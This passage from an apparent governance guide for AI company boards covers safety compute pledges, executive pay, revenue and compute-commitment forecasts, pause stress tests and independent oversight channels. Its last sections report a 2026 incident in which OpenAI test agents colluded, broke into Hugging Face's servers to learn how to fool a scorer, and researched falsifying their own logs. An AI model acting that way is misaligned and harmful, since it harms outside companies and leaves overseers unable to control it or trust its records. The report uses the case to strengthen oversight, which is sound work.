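A board that wants to track such a pledge has to settle which projects count, what total the percentage refers to and what period it covers before it sees any numbers. It should ask for the chip-hours that researchers used, which job-scheduling software records, because budgeted chips may never arrive. It should also ask which requests for chips management refused or delayed, and what type of chip researchers used, since an hour on old hardware supports less research.

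Safety research's share of computing power can fall without neglect, because some of the work depends more on talented researchers than on chips, and one huge training run can shrink every other team's share for a quarter. But if the share falls for two years while the refusals accumulate, management should have to explain why. An alignment researcher from outside the company should decide which projects count as safety research, because otherwise the category will tend to grow whenever the share looks low.

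### What has safety cost lately?

A company's stated purpose doesn't determine how it will act. The Los Angeles Times compares Anthropic's stated purpose with "Don't be evil", Google's motto when it went public in 2004. Within seven years the Federal Trade Commission had charged Google with deceiving users about privacy, and Google later paid a $22.5 million penalty in a second privacy case. It settled both cases without admitting wrongdoing.

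Past decisions are better evidence. Directors can ask for a list of every decision in the last year in which the safer option was expected to cost money, with the estimate made at the time, who decided, and the result. The list has to include cases in which the company chose the less safe option. If management can't find any decisions to list, either the goals coincided all year or nobody recorded the conflicts.

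Anthropic could put its refusal of the Pentagon's terms on such a list. It could also include its decision in April 2026 to offer Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, which Financial Express reported in *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). The cost of each needs checking, because a limited launch also saves scarce chips and a well-publicized refusal can win other customers. Decisions that nobody outside the company heard about at the time are stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview in February and disclosed it only in August. An analyst who understands the company's pricing can estimate what it gave up.

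Directors should also ask which safety projects would continue if they brought in no revenue. They can have the head of research sort current projects by whether they help sales, reduce them or make no difference, then look at what happened to each group the last time chips ran short. If management cut only projects that don't help sales, it was choosing which safety work to keep by its commercial value. People can easily game this test once they expect it, since they can claim a future customer for almost any project, so the board should have an outside researcher sort a sample independently.

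### Reading the bonus terms

Directors set executive pay, and its terms show what they have told executives to care about. Anthropic pays its executives mostly in shares that vest over several years, which it says aligns their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The awards it made in 2026 depended on continued service and on its stock market registration taking effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* (2026), and neither condition concerns safety.

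Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, estimates that each founder's stake would be worth up to about $30 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. A decision that moved the share price by 1% would change the value of a $30 billion stake by $300 million, more than 200 times the $1.4 million salary that Dario and Daniela Amodei each receive. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the same decision would still change the value of the remaining fifth by $60 million, or over 40 years' salary. The pledges also aren't legally binding, and a founder who plans to give money away may still want more to give.

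None of this shows that the founders put money first, and long vesting periods give them a reason to avoid a scandal. Equal pay also means that no founder earns more by winning an argument with another. Anthropic's terms look mild compared with SpaceX's, which tied Elon Musk's awards to market-value milestones along with a colony on Mars and data centers in space. But shares reward safety only as far as investors notice it, and rare or distant harm is as hard for investors to notice as it is to detect in a usage chart.

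Directors should also look at how they are paid themselves. Financial Express reports that from 2027, Anthropic's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will rise and fall with the share price. The chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust receives a fixed fee. Vas Narasimhan chairs the compensation committee and sits on the safety and risk committee, so he is well placed to connect pay with safety.

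Boards can make part of each executive's bonus depend on safety, but this is easy to do badly. Suppose an executive can earn $1 million, with 80% for revenue and 20% for safety. An executive who hits every revenue target and fails completely on safety still collects $800,000. It works better to pay no bonus, whatever the revenue, if the company breaks its safety policy or releases a model without the required approval. Boards can also hold back part of an award for several years and cancel it if a serious fault emerges.

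What the board measures matters even more, because a bonus for having few incidents gives staff a reason not to report them. Directors can instead reward prompt reporting and on-time repairs, and have someone other than the executive judge both. A specialist in incentive design should try to game the scheme before the board adopts it. The specialist should also ask about bonus terms for less senior staff, because a product manager whose bonus depends on daily users may have more influence over a chatbot's tone than the chief executive does.

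### "With no revenue we would have no influence"

Executives have a serious argument that commercial success helps safety. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), Anthropic holds that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as working on theory and writing papers. Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, which cost enormous sums to train. If the careful companies run out of money, the careless ones will train those models without them. Dario Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's commercial weight will help him influence the industry's direction, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025).

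Much of this is right. OpenAI would have had little reason to match a promise from an unknown company, and a company without other customers could hardly have refused the Pentagon. Researchers outside the companies, such as those at METR and UK AISI, have influence without selling models, but they depend on developers for access.

The argument justifies earning enough to stay at the frontier, but it doesn't show that every further sale makes the world safer. Revenue also pays for the AI race. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to pay for a race toward more autonomous AI even though it admits that safety may not keep up. The argument also sets no limit on compromise, because any compromise can look worthwhile if it preserves influence for a more important occasion, and the next occasion can always look more important.

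A board can set the stopping point by asking management what the influence is for and when it expects to use it. The board can then decide in advance how much the company will give up, for instance up to $500 million in sales this year to finish its work on monitoring. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be less than 1% of a year's revenue. If management says the company can't afford that much, directors should ask how much it could afford, and how much of that amount it gave up last year.

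## Can the revenue and compute projections be believed?

A frontier developer has to judge how much it can afford to give up for safety mostly from forecasts of how much money it will have. It has to order computing capacity long before it knows how many customers will want it. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A developer that orders too little has to turn customers away or rent expensive capacity at short notice, and one that orders too much pays for unused chips.

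*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) compares the two sides of this bet, as set out in the company's October 2026 prospectus. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, and about 80% came from customers who pay for what they use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little people use Claude.

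### What counts as revenue?

A company recognises revenue once it has delivered the service, while run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic multiplies its consumption fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees.

Run rate and recognised revenue can be far apart. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts Anthropic's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) put its recognised revenue for that year at $4.59 billion. Both numbers are right, because the run rate shows the pace after a year of rapid growth. That makes it the better starting point for a forecast if customers keep spending, but it also magnifies one-off purchases. A customer that spends $100 million on a single project in the 28 days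 used to calculate the run rate adds $1.3 billion to it. Directors can ask to see each month's run rate next to the revenue that followed.

Sales through partners raise a different problem, because the revenue figure depends on the accounting method. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, collect the money, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $16. Under gross reporting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Under net reporting, it records $84 of revenue. The profit is the same, but the company looks bigger under gross reporting.

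Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025, or 47% of its revenue, and paid them roughly $351 million in fees, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic lists such fees as operating expenses, which implies that it reports revenue gross, before subtracting them. This is legitimate if accounting rules treat Anthropic as the seller and the cloud company as its agent. Before comparing the company's growth or margins with a rival's, a board should check that the rival reports revenue the same way.

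Directors also have reason to ask about the fees themselves. In the first half of 2026, cloud partners brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $7.8 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that went to the cloud companies for those sales, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, more than twice the 2025 rate. But some of it may have gone to other partners or paid for other work. Management can easily explain where the money went, but a director who looks only at revenue wouldn't know to ask.

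Remaining performance obligations are sales that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet delivered. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of these in June, equal to only 15% of the compute and other commitments that fall due in the year from October. Customers who pay as they go may stay for years, so the low percentage doesn't mean that they are about to leave. The contracted total can also rise because the company cut its prices. Anthropic has been offering large customers cheaper tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. When the total goes up, the board should ask how big the discounts were.

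Anthropic also depends on five customers for about a quarter of its revenue, though none supplies more than 10%. Directors should ask who they are, how quickly each could switch to another model, and whether one event could drive several of them away. They should also ask how much of the forecast revenue comes from customers who break the company's terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue. That is about $2 billion in nine months. These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic should lose this revenue if it enforces its terms, so a forecast that includes it assumes that the company won't enforce them.

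Cape Fear Advisors calculates that OpenAI got about 9% of its 2025 revenue from two of its own investors, Microsoft and SoftBank. The revenue is real, because OpenAI delivered a service for it. But an investor may buy partly to support the value of its stake, and may stop buying when it sells that stake. A board can exclude sales to investors and check whether growth still looks as strong.

The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing. Anthropic also spends heavily on chips and cloud services from companies in this group, so in a downturn it could lose a source of capital and a source of chips at the same time.

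### Most of the $80.7 billion loss was not spending

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times its revenue. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are debts that turn into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and that the company had to record the increase as a loss.

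Suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that will convert into 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion. The company still counts the note as a debt, so it records an $8 billion loss, although it hasn't paid anything. The investor records a gain. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

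The revaluation of notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss. Subtracting it leaves about $8.4 billion, which still overstates what the business lost because most of it comes from other items below the operating line. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Updated S-1* (2026) did a similar subtraction on a draft of the prospectus and called the result, $8.7 billion, the underlying burn. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the company exceeded revenue, was only $693 million. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion and considers the company profitable.

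The notes do reduce existing shareholders' stake, since the lenders end up owning a valuable part of the company. But a director who wants to know whether the company can pay its bills should look at operating results and cash. The revaluation can even be misleading, because if Anthropic's value had fallen while the notes were outstanding, the company would have recorded a gain on them and might have reported a large profit even in a bad quarter.

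The third quarter was a better test of the business. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

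In the two months before the listing, published estimates of Anthropic's commitments ranged from $417 billion to more than $900 billion. Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its October prospectus, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and differed on what to include. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), for example, counted seven named suppliers. Anthropic filled in the table on November 2, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the figures. A further amendment raised the total, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

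| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Long-term commitments in early 2026 | Business Standard |
| $518 billion | Infrastructure spending over ten years, as reported in September | Observer |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing only, in the October filing | Kahn |
| $637 billion | Seven named suppliers, in the October filing | Kahawatungu |
| $750 billion | Cloud computing plus leased chips, at most | Kahn |
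| $807 billion | Listed contracts at their highest value | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, including leases that have not started | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | The same, eight days later | Observer |

So Anthropic didn't double its commitments in those two months. The lowest figure describes early 2026, and much of the remaining difference comes from what people counted. But the company also kept signing contracts, and its commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

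About $447.5 billion of the official total falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total is for contracts that Anthropic may be able to end, or that have conditions to meet before they start. The total also leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for capacity without a fixed price commitment. Anthropic's commitments therefore range from about $680 billion to $1.07 trillion, depending on what a director includes.

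A compute contract's headline value can be much larger than the amount the company is committed to pay. SpaceX's prospectus described a deal under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $45 billion over three years. But Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic can leave from 2027 with 90 days' notice, and would then owe less than $4 billion. The exit clause protects Anthropic from paying for idle chips, but SpaceX can leave too, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Anthropic could lose chips it needs.

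A board should therefore ask instead what the company would owe in each year if it cancelled everything it could today, since management can no longer avoid that spending.

### OpenAI's plans are harder to check

OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, and Altman has said the listing won't happen this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Outsiders therefore have no public prospectus. But the journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited results for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. About half of the costs were payments to Microsoft. The net loss was $60.4 billion, and the gap of about $40 billion between the operating and net losses has the same kind of explanation as Anthropic's.

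In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The second figure is less than half the first, but it covers a shorter period. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years would mean $875 billion in the five years to 2030, so the new figure is about 30% lower. If OpenAI had always meant to spend most of the money after 2030, it may not have cut its plans.

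The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in.

Management should revise its plans when the facts change, and directors need to know which facts changed. A lower compute budget could mean that chips have become more efficient, that management expects fewer customers, or that lenders have refused financing. Directors can ask for a one-page reconciliation of the old and new plans, with a dollar figure for each reason.

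### Forecasts miss in both directions

Some startling forecasts have come true. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic was projecting a revenue run rate of $9 billion by the end of the year, up from about $1 billion at the start. Anthropic met that projection. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025) reported in spring 2025 that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $12 billion that year. OpenAI did slightly better. A director who had halved both forecasts out of prudence would have been badly wrong.

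Anthropic's revenue grew faster than planned in the second quarter of 2026 and slower than planned in the third. Amodei has said that the company planned its capacity for tenfold growth in a year, or about 78% a quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply revenue about 35 times, and the second less than five times.

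If the fourth quarter only matches the third, Anthropic will have earned about $50 billion in 2026, or 11 times its 2025 revenue. The annual forecast would then look excellent, but it would have been little help to whoever ordered the chips, because a customer who wants to use Claude in April can't use a data centre that opens in October. That shortage of compute led Anthropic to buy capacity on the short-term market, where it paid significantly more.

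A low forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because a company can't sell capacity it never ordered. Anthropic reports that demand has consistently exceeded its supply of compute. The third-quarter slowdown may therefore be due partly to a shortage of chips and partly to the weaker models that Mowshowitz blames. More chips would fix only the shortage, so a board should ask management how much each cause contributed before it approves more capacity.

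A company that orders too little compute loses sales and pays high rents for a while, but ordering far too much may bankrupt it. Executives also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, as the studies of finance chiefs found, so the board should ask for a low case that management finds slightly embarrassing.

### What happened to others who made similar forecasts?

Reference-class forecasting starts with other people's results. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, developed it from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It has three steps:

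1. Choose a group of similar past projects.
2. Find out how their results compared with their forecasts.
3. Place the new project within that range, and move it away from the middle only for a good reason.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that rail projects cost on average about 45% more than forecast, and that new lines carried about half the expected passengers. In guidance based on such records, the British government told planners to add 40% to a rail budget for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% for an 80% chance. The planners of the earlier lines had also believed that their projects were better managed than most, so that belief is little reason to add less.

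Anthropic's revenue is hard to forecast from other companies' growth because few companies are comparable. Alex Clayton of the investment firm Meritech said in May 2025 that he had looked at more than 200 software companies that went public and had never seen growth like Anthropic's. Its run rate had just grown from $1 billion to $3 billion in five months, while the data company Snowflake took six quarters to grow from $1 billion to $2 billion. A forecaster who relied on those 200 companies would have expected a sharp slowdown, but Anthropic's run rate tripled again by December.

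Some projections still deserve doubt. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to grow from about $52 billion in 2026 to more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion* (2026). Amazon took twelve years to grow by a similar amount, from $48 billion in 2011 to $575 billion in 2023. Goldman was the lead bank selling Anthropic's shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic. It had already led SpaceX's listing and forecast $322 billion of revenue in 2030 for that company's AI division. A board can add up the forecasts for all the main competitors and ask which customers would pay the total, and from which budgets.

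The stock market hasn't settled whether the projections can be believed. Anthropic amended its prospectus at least three times, most recently in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and sold its shares at $83, above its initial range. They closed just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Early analysts' estimates ranged from a fair value of $92 to a two-year target of $155. Directors have better documents than the public ones available to buyers.

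Reference classes are more useful for costs. Thousands of people have built data centres, connected them to the grid and waited for equipment, and their delays are on record. Directors can ask which deliveries were late at the last twenty comparable sites. They should agree on the comparison group before seeing the results. Otherwise, management can keep narrowing the definition of "comparable" until only the sites without delays remain.

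### A stress test that fits on one page

A stress test asks what would happen to a plan if its assumptions failed. The company here is invented. It earned $25 billion this year and plans to earn $100 billion next year. Other costs, such as salaries and partner fees, take 20% of revenue. It has also signed take-or-pay commitments, contracts under which it pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, and these cost $60 billion a year. The board wants to know how well revenue covers those payments:

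coverage = revenue × (1 − other cost share) ÷ fixed compute payments

If the plan works, coverage is 100 × 0.8 ÷ 60, or 1.33. If revenue reaches only $60 billion, coverage is 0.8 and the company is $12 billion short, even though revenue has more than doubled. To break even, it has to triple its revenue to $75 billion.

Now suppose that a quarter of the new capacity arrives six months late, or that competition forces prices down by 30%.

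| What happens | Revenue ($ billion) | Fixed payments ($ billion) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | 100 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Revenue only reaches 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.80 |
| Capacity is late, and payments wait for delivery | 87.5 | 52.5 | 1.33 |
| Capacity is late, but payments start anyway | 87.5 | 60 | 1.17 |
| Capacity is late, payments wait, and the company rents replacements at double the price | 100 | 67.5 | 1.19 |
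| Prices fall 30% and usage doesn't rise | 70 | 60 | 0.93 |
| Capacity is late, payments start anyway, and prices fall 30% | 61.25 | 60 | 0.82 |

Late data centres don't hurt coverage if the company doesn't have to pay until delivery. So a director who hears that a site is behind schedule should ask to see the payment clause before asking about the construction.

Falling prices are more dangerous in this example, because the compute bill stays the same. Usage would have to rise 43% to make up for a 30% price cut, and the company may not have the chips to serve it. More efficient models help, but only if the company can sell the capacity they free up. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

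The formula slightly overstates the company's coverage because it assumes that other costs shrink with revenue, and salaries don't. If other costs stay at $20 billion when prices fall 30%, coverage is 0.83 instead of 0.93.

A rough calculation for Anthropic is less alarming than the headline total. It has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. Partner fees and marketing alone took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's figures. If all costs outside the commitments, including those two, take 35% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $109 billion of revenue in that year, 60% above its third-quarter pace. From October 2027 through 2030, the listed commitments average about $116 billion a year, which would require about $179 billion of annual revenue, or 2.6 times the third-quarter pace.

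This is plausible for a company that grew 47% in a single quarter, but it isn't safe. The 35% is a guess, the payments probably rise toward the end of the period, and the total excludes the capacity without fixed prices. If growth stopped in 2027, Anthropic would have trouble within a few years.

### How long a pause does the plan survive?

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as adding that it would not bend to business pressure. A company with large fixed payments can make that promise sincerely and later be unable to afford to keep it.

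Suppose the invented company's extra $75 billion depends on a new model and would arrive evenly over the year, at $6.25 billion a month. The company can lose $25 billion of revenue before coverage falls below 1, so the plan survives a delay of four months. If prices also fall by 10%, it survives less than three months. If they fall by 25%, it cannot survive any delay, and a safety problem that holds up the new model threatens the company's existence. The compute contract the board approved a year earlier now makes it harder to delay the model for safety reasons, even though the board never voted to put revenue before safety.

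Each extra month of delay costs this company $5 billion after other costs, so a cash reserve of $20 billion would extend the limit from four months to eight.

The financial effect of a pause also depends on what is paused. Pausing training leaves current sales untouched, and some of the idle chips may be able to serve customers. Delaying a release gives up growth, and withdrawing a model that customers already use cuts revenue immediately. A board should therefore ask for a separate limit for each kind of pause.

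An Anthropic executive who said this winter that compute commitments ruled out a three-month delay would be wrong. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and share placement added about $105 billion before fees. Together, these sums would cover the listed commitments for more than two years without any revenue, if there were no other costs. The claim might be true in 2029, when the bills are larger and Anthropic may have spent the reserve. Goldman expects Anthropic to use about $78 billion of cash by the end of 2027.

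Anthropic warned in its November 2 amendment that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic is also considering requiring people to review decisions in some of its research. Meeting the definition or requiring these reviews could slow work on the next models while the payments continue.

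Directors have most control over this before the company signs a compute contract. They can require the company's plan to withstand a minimum delay to any release, such as six months, and refuse any contract that would leave it unable to do so. Management may then have to negotiate for later start dates, a right to resell capacity, or a right to cancel. Such terms usually raise the price per chip. The board can compare that premium, which buys the company the freedom to stop, with the weekly cost of delay.

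### Who can read these figures?

An accountant who knows how technology companies recognise revenue can check the starting figures, including gross sales and revenue from investors. But an audit covers only past results, so it can't confirm a forecast. Even Anthropic's nine-month results were unaudited. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's auditor won't have to name the matters it found hardest to check until the company's first annual report after the listing.

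The board needs someone who has financed power stations, pipelines or data centres to read the contracts. That person will check what triggers each payment, who pays if a site is late, whether missing one payment lets other lenders demand their money too, and how sound the suppliers' finances are. Anthropic has warned that partners may fail to raise the money for chips it is counting on. In one arrangement, a separate company with about $35 billion of debt bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Directors need to know who would control the chips if the leasing company failed.

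Finally, the board needs an engineer who knows chips and power supply. Anthropic has signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, due for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. The engineer can find out whether the grid connection is on schedule by calling the utility instead of asking the team that chose the site. They can also judge how long the equipment will stay competitive. If chips need replacing every five years, Anthropic will have to fill the building with chips four times before the lease ends, and a plan that includes only the first set omits most of the cost.

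## Where can directors get evidence and expertise that management does not control?

An engineer can ask the utility about a grid connection and get an answer that management did not influence. A board usually has no comparable source on model safety, because almost everyone who knows how a frontier model behaves either works for the company that built it or needs the company's permission to examine it. Directors still have seven channels for getting independent evidence and expertise.

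| Channel | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who may publish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company | Directors' audit committee | All records, in principle | Nobody; the report goes to directors | Management fills the auditors' year with other work |
| Private meetings with safety staff | Company, in staff time | Directors | Whatever staff know and dare to say | Nobody | Management picks who attends |
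| Protected reports by employees | Company | The employee | What the employee has seen | The employee, within legal limits | Fear of dismissal |
| Advisers the board hires | Company, on the board's order | Directors | Whatever directors insist on | The board | The adviser hopes for work from management |
| Outside evaluators | Donors or the company | Evaluator and management, by negotiation | Models and selected data, often for days | The evaluator, after the company's redactions | Too little time; fear of losing access |
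| Embedded evaluators | Donors or the company | Evaluator and management, by negotiation | Closer to an employee's, for weeks or months | The evaluator, within agreed limits | Restricted contacts; too much to read |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within a voluntary agreement | Mostly models, often shortly before release | The institute, subject to confidentiality | Late access; political pressure |

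The company pays for most of these sources, and a board can't do much about that, but it can decide who signs the contract, who may cancel it and who reads the findings first.

### Channels inside the company

Internal auditors are good at checking whether information reaches the people who need it. The leaders who dealt with OpenAI's server crash in July did not know that another team had noticed agents exchanging messages in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An auditor with no training in machine learning could have picked ten alerts at random and checked whether each had reached the person who should have received it. That might have exposed the gap within a week.

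The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not, so Anthropic's directors have to insist on one themselves. Management can keep auditors away from safety work without refusing them anything, by filling their time with expense claims and sales contracts. The audit committee should therefore approve the yearly audit plan, including the number of days for safety, and should itself appoint and dismiss the chief auditor.

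Directors of listed companies commonly meet the outside auditors with no executives in the room, and they can do the same with safety staff. The meetings need fixed dates, because if researchers see directors only when something has gone wrong, their colleagues will know that any meeting is about a problem. Directors should also choose some of the attendees themselves, perhaps by picking two or three names at random from the staff list. They can ask what each person requested and didn't get, and which of management's slides they would have written differently.

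Some employees will speak only if nobody can identify them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly reporting is far too slow for some dangers. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and four days later its agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. A board can ask for urgent reports to reach a named director within a day.

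Legal protection doesn't remove employees' fear of speaking up. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Mowshowitz adds that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. If Balesni is right that employees are afraid, the directors have lost evidence even if every dismissal was fair. The directors could have their own lawyer read the three files, and could require the safety committee's consent before the company dismisses anyone over contact with an evaluator.

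That lawyer should not depend on management for the job. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a listed company has had the power to hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Anthropic's committee now has that power by law. OpenAI is still private, so its directors depend on their own governing documents and on the nonprofit's right to reasonable resources. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, but a competent expert can still have a conflict of interest. A firm that earns $200,000 from the board and $20 million from management has a strong financial reason to keep management happy. Directors should ask how much a firm earns from each, and they should sign the contract before they need advice, because an incident can end before the two sides agree on terms.

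### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back some data, called a flag, as proof. Before July, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

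OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board they had made and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on the company's servers and took credentials and some private data. A few agents recognised this was wrong and refused to take part.

By then the agents could already produce the flags. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

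OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. It found evidence of its agents' role on July 20, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Until then, a board that relied on management's reports would have heard that another company had a security problem.

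### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, published a joint 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It describes the investigators' terms of access in unusual detail.

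The three investigators took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They spent six days at its offices, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and read the agents' raw chains of thought. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the model that led the attack because OpenAI had locked it away, even from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important, and they reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted in the text.

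OpenAI originally planned to give the investigators two days. During the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had touched the message board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. If OpenAI had kept to the original schedule, the public would have got an independent analysis of evidence that the company had picked. OpenAI deserves credit for fixing this, but it had no obligation to do so.

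The outside investigators' main contribution was to explain why the agents acted as they did. They showed from the agents' own reasoning that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, whereas many press reports had assumed they were trying to steal the test's answers. The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters to any director who plans to rely on logs after the next incident. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, apparently experiments.

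OpenAI's account covers what the outsiders never saw. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents had risen during a training run that fed into the main model, so the problem began well before July. It admitted that the systems that monitor a model's reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. It also estimated that the protections around its public products would have cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, which were the subject of one of the seven questions on the outsiders' agreed list.

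That list did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, whether the agents would have done worse things, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's fixes would help. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months.

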